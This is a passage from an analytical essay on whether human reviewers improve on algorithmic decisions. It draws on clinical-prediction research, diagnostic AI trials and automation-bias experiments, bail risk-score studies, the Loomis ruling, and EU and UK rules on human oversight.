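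1. Politicians promise to reform welfare. They ought to settle whether its purpose is to help families become independent or only to maintain them.
2. Costs are rising, so the agency buys a computer system. Computers are good at keeping track of transactions, so the project concentrates on fraud and standard reports.
3. A caseworker has 150 hours a month for 50 families, or three hours each. The new forms reduce this to one hour, and her manager gives her 150 families.
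4. The system reports three times as many cases per worker and fewer improper payments. It has no space to record whether a family is any closer to managing alone.
5. The next year's debate is about how to reduce improper payments further.

The welfare office no longer has time to help families become independent, although nobody formally decided to abandon that goal. Mowshowitz cited Ida Hoos's study of an attempt in 1960s California to apply systems analysis to welfare. The analysts knew little about welfare and built their model around what computers could do. Mowshowitz acknowledged that computers might reduce paperwork and help people get benefits they were entitled to, and that the effects on social workers were still guesswork.

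The example supports his view that bureaucracy is the stronger cause. An office with paper forms and an ambitious manager could take every step except the purchase, only more slowly. A rule limiting each caseworker to 50 families would leave two hours free for visits, even with the computer. But the computer still matters because, as Mowshowitz noted, an agency will not easily dismantle an expensive system, and its administrators have a growing incentive to ask for a bigger one.

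Mowshowitz was suspicious of demands for measurement, which puts him at odds with McCarthy. The sociologist Edward Peeples had gathered anecdotes suggesting that thousands of poor Americans were eating pet food, and he refused calls for a national survey because hardly anyone would admit to it. Mowshowitz thought that insisting on "hard data" here could be a way of ignoring the poor. He was right that some harms are hard to count and will be missed if only counted harms matter. But without a count, nobody can tell whether Peeples's thousands were really hundreds, which matters when a government has to decide how much to spend.

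The lecture also shows a limit to Buchanan's remedy. In a large organisation each official is responsible for one technical step, and Mowshowitz described the result as responsibility that is "everywhere and nowhere". Even if a program explained itself perfectly, Mrs Hale might still have nobody to ask if one official is responsible for the form, another for the income limit and a third for the computer.

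He expected medicine to go the same way as welfare, with physicians supervising less qualified staff who treated patients with the help of diagnostic programs. He also compared judgement to a motor skill, which people have to cultivate, and feared that it would waste away in those who rarely got to use it. If so, the new arrangement would rely on physicians' judgement to catch the programs' mistakes while giving them less and less practice at diagnosis.

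## Doctors and diagnostic programs: whether a human reviewer adds accuracy

Mowshowitz feared that physicians who supervised diagnostic programs would lose their skill from lack of practice. Psychologists had already raised the more awkward possibility that even a clinician in regular practice might add little to the accuracy of a formula simple enough to work out on paper.

### Clinicians and formulas

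In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book about two ways of making predictions about people. A clinician can study the facts of a case and form an opinion, or somebody can use a formula that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the total. Meehl discussed about 20 studies that compared the two methods on the same question, such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as human judgement.

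In one early comparison, a hospital's psychiatrists predicted how psychiatric patients would do after electroshock therapy, and their predictions were compared with those from a scale that scored facts about each patient. The scale still relied on clinicians, because many of these "facts" were the psychiatrists' own rather vague impressions. Staff also judged the results afterwards and probably remembered some of their predictions, which would have favoured the psychiatrists. Even so, the scale's predictions were much more accurate. People are good at collecting information but seem to be weaker at combining it. A psychiatrist may give a long illness a lot of weight in one patient and little in the next, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time.

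*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of fixed rules. The rules equalled or beat clinicians across a wide range of subjects, and they kept their advantage over experienced judges as well as beginners. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that human judgement is especially useful face to face. Because these studies mostly tested clinicians against rules, they leave open whether a clinician who has seen a rule's prediction can improve on it.

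Meehl gave an example in which anyone could correct a formula. Suppose the formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that its makers may never have come across one in their sample.

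The professor's broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because the fact is certain, it almost settles the outcome, and the formula did not take it into account. A hunch that a patient seems unusually determined to get better meets none of these conditions. Meehl did not mean the example as general permission to override formulas, because a clinician who finds a special circumstance in every second patient is in effect predicting without the formula.

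### Mycin's blind test

Mycin, the rule-based expert system for infections, did a harder job than Meehl's formulas. It had to recommend drugs for a seriously ill patient before the laboratory had identified the microbe. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared it with doctors on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. This time the team disguised it:

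- A physician who did not know Mycin's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records.
- Mycin, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment that the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case.
- Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions, without knowing that a program had written any of them.

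| | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mycin | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%, so Mycin did well, though its lead over the best of them was only 52 favourable ratings to 50. The specialists also rank differently in the two columns, as the highest-rated one missed a microbe and the lowest-rated one covered them all. In one case Mycin prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges, but the other four marked it down because they wanted a second drug as well. When experts differ this much, measured accuracy depends partly on which experts are judging.

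Nobody in the test reviewed Mycin's advice, so the result shows that the program could match specialists but not what a specialist would have added to it. Its makers had intended to try it on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work*, their chapter looking back on the project, reports that they never did, and that they retired its knowledge of infections in 1978, the year before the results of the blind test appeared.

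### When overriding helps

Suppose a hospital had put a doctor in charge of checking a program of this kind. The program answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and gets 900 right. The doctor answers the same questions independently and is right 80% of the time, both when the program is right and when it is wrong. Whenever the two disagree, the doctor's answer stands.

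The program makes 100 errors, and the doctor corrects 80 of them. But the doctor also changes 20% of the program's 900 correct answers to wrong ones, which adds 180 errors. The second column repeats the calculation for a more accurate program.

| | Program right in 900 | Program right in 990 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 180 | 198 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 31% | 4% |
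| Errors left at the end | 200 | 200 |

The last row is the same for both programs because, if the doctor prevails in every disagreement, the final diagnosis is always the doctor's. The hospital then gains no accuracy by paying for a program.

Each correct override removes one error and each wrong override adds one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The same is true of a judge who departs from a bail score. The doctor in the example is not a bad doctor, but overrides far too often to meet this standard. If the same doctor overrode the better program in only 12 cases, where something looked like a broken leg, and was right in 7, errors would fall from 10 to 8.

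How often a doctor's overrides must be right to do more good than harm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing an infection does twenty times as much harm as an unneeded course of antibiotics, a doctor who overrides the program only to add treatment does more good than harm as long as she is wrong fewer than twenty times for each time she is right.

### What experiments find on average

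Experiments can test whether people override a program at the right moments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, a program alone and the two together. Some of the people were doctors, and others were students or paid online workers. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the program's output.

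To compare tasks with different scoring, the study expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The combinations of people and programs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. A hospital that knew which was better could, on average, have got better results by using only that one.

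The average hides a split that fits the override arithmetic quite well. Where people alone were better than the program, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the program alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the program's by 0.54. One experiment included in the study used the same design for three tasks, two of which illustrate the split:

| | People alone | Program alone | Together |
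|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the bird task, people improved accuracy by overruling the program. If the person's mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, at least one of the two would have been right about 95% of the time, and their combined accuracy came fairly close to that. On hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88%, but the pairs scored below the program's own 73%, so people would have done better to accept all of its answers.

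Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but people may instead mostly keep their own answers and get a little help from the program whatever its quality. If so, people using the program would beat both the program alone and their own unaided work only when they were already better than the program.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of program. Two years later, the same researchers had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, which produces text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) took 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with such a program did better than people without one, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the program alone. In these, people with the program did worse than whichever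 did better alone, the people or the program, by 0.35 standard deviations.

So better technology has not obviously made people better at combining their answers with a machine's, but the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which probably cover few of the newest models. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly favours that performer, because luck partly determines which one scores higher.

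Both studies bear on Buchanan's hope that a program would be safer if it showed its reasoning. In the first, explanations made no significant difference. In the second, people gained more from programs that gave explanations, though that comparison was exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways. Dividing the work looked more promising in the second study, where combinations did better when the person and the program handled different parts of a task than when both answered the whole question and the person chose between the answers.

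### Trials with doctors

In late 2023 a Stanford-led team ran a trial that people still cite as proof that doctors add nothing (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The team gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use their usual reference sources and GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The other half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps.

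Doctors typically scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When a researcher gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, it scored 92%. These scores measure reasoning, so 92% is not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly.

The trial is weaker evidence against human review than it looks, because nobody showed the doctors the model's answers, which scored 92%, and asked them to check them. The doctors given GPT-4 typed their own questions, and more than a third of them had used the chatbot once or never, whereas the researcher used instructions that the team had refined beforehand. The trial did not measure whether the doctors asked poor questions or saw the right diagnosis and dismissed it. It does show that doctors given access to a good program do not necessarily become as accurate as the program.

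Programs that mark suspicious spots on images have a better record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, describes the completed Swedish trial MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read either by two radiologists in the standard way or by radiologists with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. The rate of false alarms was the same, with both groups correctly clearing 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the AI-supported readers had probably not missed more dangerous tumours while finding the extra ones.

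Trials of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, look similar. Doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a program can mark possible ones on the screen. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with the program and 46.6% without it. The gain was clear among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies but not among the less experienced.

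These trials show what a program adds to doctors. To find out whether a human check improves accuracy, a trial would have to measure what doctors add to a program, which requires a group in which the program decides alone. Neither trial had such a group, and a program that only marks spots on a screen could not have worked alone because it cannot steer the camera. There is some indirect evidence that the doctors were useful. The Danish doctors did not remove significantly more harmless tissue when they had the program, which suggests that they were rejecting many of its false alarms. Sánchez describes a program that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its answers. It detected 87% of those who had the disease and cleared 91% of those who did not. These results met the American regulator's targets, but nobody measured whether a specialist's review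 would have improved them.

A spot marked on an X-ray may also be easier to check than a diagnosis. A radiologist can decide in seconds whether the spot resembles a tumour, but checking a written argument for a rare form of hepatitis takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient from scratch. Sánchez thinks this could explain why the image programs helped and GPT-4 did not, but calls it an untested hypothesis. If he is right, a reviewer's usefulness depends less on how capable the program is than on whether it gives answers in a form the reviewer can check quickly.

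### Following bad advice

The override arithmetic is based on a doctor who decides without seeing the program's answer, but reviewers usually see it first. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had made. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

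| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, and experience reduced it without removing it. The experimenters made the "AI" wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain. But the results undermine the common assumption that a doctor who is right 80% of the time will catch 80% of a program's errors. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the program gave good advice, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong and their review was needed.

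A program can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without a program's marks. Of the cancers the program missed, the readers typically found 71% unaided and 39% with the program. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The test was small and had an unusual number of errors, but it suggests that a reader who uses a program may be a poor safeguard against the cancers it misses.

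Training may not cure the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The problem is also not specific to AI. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it misled them about equally.

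Automation bias can lead to fewer errors than independent judgement. With the program that gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, a doctor who always agrees leaves 10 errors, while one who overrides it at every disagreement leaves 200. But the doctor who always agrees adds nothing to the program's accuracy, so a hospital is wrong to count her signature as a safety measure.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also rely on a program too little. A doctor who has formed a first impression may dismiss a correct suggestion that contradicts it, and some people dislike taking advice from machines. Vaccaro and colleagues mention both too much and too little reliance as possible reasons why combinations of people and machines disappoint. Readers cannot tell the two apart from an average result, because a group could include some doctors who accepted every suggestion and others who rejected them all.

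Ignoring a program can be reasonable, though. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who learned to dismiss its alerts would usually have been right, but she would also have dismissed the real ones. Her habit would be a sensible response to that program, even if it looked like prejudice against machines. It would become dangerous if the hospital switched to a better program without telling her.

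The hospitals had used the model without recognising how badly it performed. Staff see alerts one patient at a time, and a single false alarm is little evidence of a program's general reliability. It was even harder for a doctor to notice the fault in a commercial program that chose patients for extra help, using past spending on their care as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the program failed to select many of them. A doctor looking at one such patient might have found the low score puzzling, but could not have detected the pattern from it. Researchers found it by examining the records of nearly 50,000 patients. An auditor with a year's results can therefore be a better check on some errors than a doctor at every bedside, though the audit comes too late to help the patients whose records it covers.

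### Losing practice

Some evidence now supports Mowshowitz's fear that judgement would waste away. Four Polish centres introduced a program for spotting adenomas, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the program with those from the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

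If the program caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients. The cause is far from certain, because nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the patients who had unaided examinations in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The season also changed. Three months is a rather short time for experts to lose a skill. They may just have got used to waiting for the program's marks and watched the screen less carefully, a habit that a few weeks without the program might correct.

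Even a real loss would not by itself be a reason to give up the program. Suppose that it raises detection by 12.5 percentage points when it is on, as in Denmark, and that its use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. If $s$ is the share of examinations done with the program, the clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as

$$12.5\,s > 6\,(1-s),$$

which holds once $s$ is above about a third. The numbers come from different countries and should not bear much weight. The size of the program's benefit is itself in dispute, since according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), some recent studies of everyday practice have questioned whether it helps as much as the early trials suggested.

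The loss could also make doctors less useful as reviewers. The clinic may find more adenomas in total while its doctors get worse at finding the ones the program misses, just as everyone becomes more satisfied with the system. A clinic could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations unaided and measuring the results, although those patients might object to getting the old method.

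### Unusual patients

Defenders of human review often grant that programs may be better on average, but argue that doctors are needed for unusual cases. Most of the evidence above does not test this. Goh and colleagues excluded extremely rare diseases from their six cases. Even a trial as large as MASAI would include only about five women in each group with a condition that affects one in 10,000, far too few to show which approach handled it better.

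A program can be well ahead on average and still need help with unusual patients. Imagine 10,000 patients, 100 of them unusual:

| | 9,900 ordinary patients | 100 unusual patients | All 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program right | 9,801 (99%) | 40 | 9,841 |
| Doctor right | 9,405 (95%) | 70 | 9,475 |

In a trial, the program would get more diagnoses right than the doctor. But if the doctor took over only the unusual patients, 30 more people would get the right diagnosis than with the program alone. The doctor would not have to be very good at recognising these patients. Each ordinary patient taken over by mistake would reduce the number of right diagnoses by 0.04 on average, so it would take 750 such mistakes to cancel the gain.

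The calculation depends on the invented figures of 40 and 70, and nobody has shown that doctors are better than current programs with unusual patients. Doctors might do worst with rare diseases because, as a medical maxim has it, one has to think of a disease to recognise it. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a rare disease stayed in Mycin's knowledge base once somebody had added it. In one of their ten cases, a week of headaches was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis. Five of the seven prescriptions that did not cover a treatable microbe were for a patient with that disease, and all of them came from people. A language model trained on a vast medical literature may have a similar advantage over a doctor who last read about the disease in a textbook.

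Meehl's professor was unusual in another sense. A broken leg is easy to understand, and the formula failed only because nobody had included that fact. Similarly, a diagnostic program can cover a rare disease and still lack a decisive fact about the patient. She may have stopped taking her tablets because she could not afford them, or have travelled somewhere she is embarrassed to mention. If the doctor finds this out and it is missing from the program's input, the doctor has good grounds for an override. This would be true even if the program were better at diagnosis than any expert, as the best chess programs are at chess.

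A doctor may contribute most by gathering the facts before the program gives an answer. Mycin worked from summaries of hospital records, and doctors had written up the cases that GPT-4 solved well. Goh and colleagues warned that their trial had not tested interviewing patients or gathering facts, and that nobody should therefore take it as support for letting a model diagnose unsupervised. A modern program can take account of a broken leg if somebody types it in, but a reviewer who reads the same summary and never meets the patient is no more likely than the program to know about it.

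## Judges, risk scores and the legal duty of human oversight

A bail judge may know no more about a defendant than a reviewer knows about a patient from reading the notes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States who decided whether to release people before trial. The judges generally decided from a printed report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes.

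### How a pretrial score works

The most important items in the report were two risk scores and a recommendation. One score was for the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, the other for the risk of arrest for a new crime. The city's program produced them like this:

- It took facts from the defendant's record, such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and whether the defendant was on probation.
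- It gave each fact a fixed number of points, based on how past defendants had behaved. The total could reach 73 for missing court and 30 for a new crime.
- It converted each total to a score from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest.
- It turned the pair of scores into a recommendation. Low scores meant release without conditions, and middling ones meant release with regular check-ins. A 6 for new crime meant detention, whatever the other score was.

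The points are a prediction of risk, but somebody had to set the rule that a 6 means jail, and so decide how much risk justifies locking up a person whom no court has convicted. In the same way, somebody had to choose the £12,000 limit for Mrs Hale's allowance.

Judges could override the recommendation for any reason that bore on the two risks. The report gave them some facts that the program did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from the officer who prepared the report. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

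### Judges who override

To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues used 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. They could not simply count how many released defendants got into trouble, because a lenient judge might have a worse record than a strict one merely from releasing riskier people. So they compared each judge with the program at the same level of leniency. Let $R_j$ be the share of defendants that judge $j$ releases and $M_j$ the share of those who then miss court or are arrested again. Let $A(R_j)$ be the share who would have done so if the city had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The judge's overrides make the predictions worse if

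$$M_j - A(R_j) > 0.$$

The difficulty is that $A(R_j)$ includes some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge faced a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to 100% to estimate misconduct under a judge who released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of several cut-off scores.

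They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the program. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The averages show how the judges could have done worse than a random draw. Out of every 100 defendants, they released 83, and about 13 of those (15.9%) got into trouble. The researchers estimated that if the judges had released all 100, the number would have been 14.7. The 17 people in jail would therefore have added only one or two cases, a lower rate than among those released. The difference is not much larger than the statistical error, so it is weak evidence that the judges systematically jailed the safer people, but they do not seem to have been good at picking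 out the dangerous ones.

A risk score cannot settle whether to jail 17 people to prevent one or two missed hearings or arrests, because that is a question about aims. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so a defendant's freedom depended partly on who was on duty. A city that wanted to treat people as equals might therefore prefer to settle the question once, in public, rather than leave it to each judge.

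The remaining 10% of judges did better than the program. Results for any one judge were too uncertain for the researchers to identify these judges reliably, so they compared the judges who had almost certainly done worse than the program with all the others. The two groups overrode the program about equally often and treated the facts in its formula similarly. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

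The groups differed in how they used the facts that the program ignored. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They were also more likely to demand money for release, whereas the better judges more often set conditions such as supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, addiction and money.

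The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, although the case revealed almost nothing about those defendants. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

So a person can add something useful to a score, even from a few extra lines of text. But a city could not easily let only its best judges override the score, because it would first have to find out who they were. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second, which suggests that a longer record might identify the best ones.

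### Eric Loomis's sentence

Bail suits this kind of study because the law gave the judges only one aim, to limit misconduct before trial. A criminal sentence is also meant to punish, deter others and reform the offender, so, as with Weizenbaum's judge, there may be no agreed answer to check it against. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a sentence.

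Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

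Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his scores, because Northpointe, the company that made it, treated the weights as a trade secret. He argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check whether the scores were accurate. He relied partly on a 1977 case in which a Florida court had sentenced a man to death using a report that the defendant's lawyers had not seen.

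The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. Mrs Hale provides the same check when she notices the £90,000. But she can also read the rules and object that the income limit is too low. Loomis could not make that kind of objection, because he did not know how much weight the program gave his arrests. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

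The court upheld the sentence but restricted what judges could do with such scores:

- They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- A score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision.
- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The report must warn that the method is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. It must also warn that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

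Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a judge who has just read "high risk" may find a criminal record more alarming, then sincerely give the record as the reason for the sentence. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but no one could test this.

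The other reasons may also be less independent of the scores than the court supposed. The trial judge said the scores had reinforced what he saw in Loomis's history. But COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so some arrests probably counted twice. The agreement between Lindemann's bombing estimate and the Air Staff's was weak evidence for a similar reason.

Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, and when the judges repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, they got few answers. Lack of understanding is usually attributed to ordinary citizens, but here a state's highest court had the same problem. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to explain on the record how relevant and reliable a score was, so that the defendant, the public and a higher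 court could follow their reasoning.

The court's rules mainly serve legitimacy rather than accuracy. The warnings might make sentences more accurate, but the court had no evidence that they would, and judges will find it hard to know how far to discount a score that may be biased by an unknown amount. The duty to give independent reasons is more useful because it gives a defendant a judge to hold responsible and reasons to challenge on appeal, however good the score is.

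### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Union has gone further and written human oversight into a general law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in courts, policing, hiring and lending. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* divides the work between the provider, who makes a system, and the deployer, who uses it:

- Design: the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
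- Purpose: oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Proportion: the measures must fit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.
- Understanding: overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly.
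- Automation bias: they must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Interpretation: they must be able to read its output correctly.
- Override: they must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or not use the system at all.
- Stopping: they must be able to halt it safely.
- Two people: if a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

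The article covers understanding and authority well, two of the four things a check needs. It does not mention time, although one could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at forty seconds a file. It also does not provide for independent information, except perhaps through the rule about two people, who may both be looking at the same photograph.

The legal duty of human oversight includes being aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a program gave them bad advice.

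It is also unclear how anyone would show that a deployer had complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. The bail study needed 62 judges and nearly 38,000 cases to measure the effect of overrides, and a town hall with two reviewers could not repeat it. A simpler test would be to mix files with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many of the system's errors they corrected and how many of its right answers they changed. The override arithmetic requires both counts, but Article 14 does not oblige anybody to collect them.

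Article 14 requires human oversight for the sake of accuracy, taken broadly to include preventing harm. Its stated purpose is to reduce risk, and it doesn't give people affected by a decision a right to speak to the overseer, though a separate article of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation. If overseers turned out to make a good system's decisions worse, the aim of reducing risk would be a reason to give them less freedom to override it.

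These duties do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, notes that the new dates no longer depend on the standards being ready. The listed uses include policing and the administration of justice. A system already on the market is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities.

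The same amendment weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, they now need only take measures to support that understanding.

Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a company would not automatically escape the high-risk rules by having an employee sign each decision. Whether the rules apply depends on how much the system actually influences the decision, and a formal signature does not necessarily change that.

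### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Before the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, had already dealt with the problem of people approving decisions without properly reviewing them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the AI researcher Cornelia Kutterer as advising that organisations planning for oversight could take cues from the GDPR.

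Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

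Whether the law applies depends on the word "solely". If a bank's computer rejects a loan and a clerk approves the rejection without reviewing it, the bank may say that a human decided. The question is more complicated when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

That was the situation in the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender received a poor score for an applicant and refused her a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA explained roughly how its scores worked but, like Northpointe, kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

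The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this rule, both companies might avoid having to explain anything, because the agency could say that it had not made the decision and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling is a sensible answer to what Mowshowitz called responsibility "everywhere and nowhere", although it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores.

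Loomis might have done no better under this ruling, even if it had applied to criminal courts, which come under different European rules. His judge claimed to have given COMPAS little weight, and an appeal court would have had trouble showing otherwise.

Article 22 serves the legitimacy reason for human oversight. It applies however accurate the computer is, and its safeguards let people contest decisions. It does not require the human's decision to be better than the computer's. The bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so they would easily satisfy a similar rule, but most of them predicted worse than the program.

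### The British changes of 2025

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the European Union, then loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22 had allowed fully automated decisions with serious effects only under its three exceptions. The new rules allow them much more generally, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

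The Act also narrows the old loophole. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a clerk signing without looking should not count as involvement.

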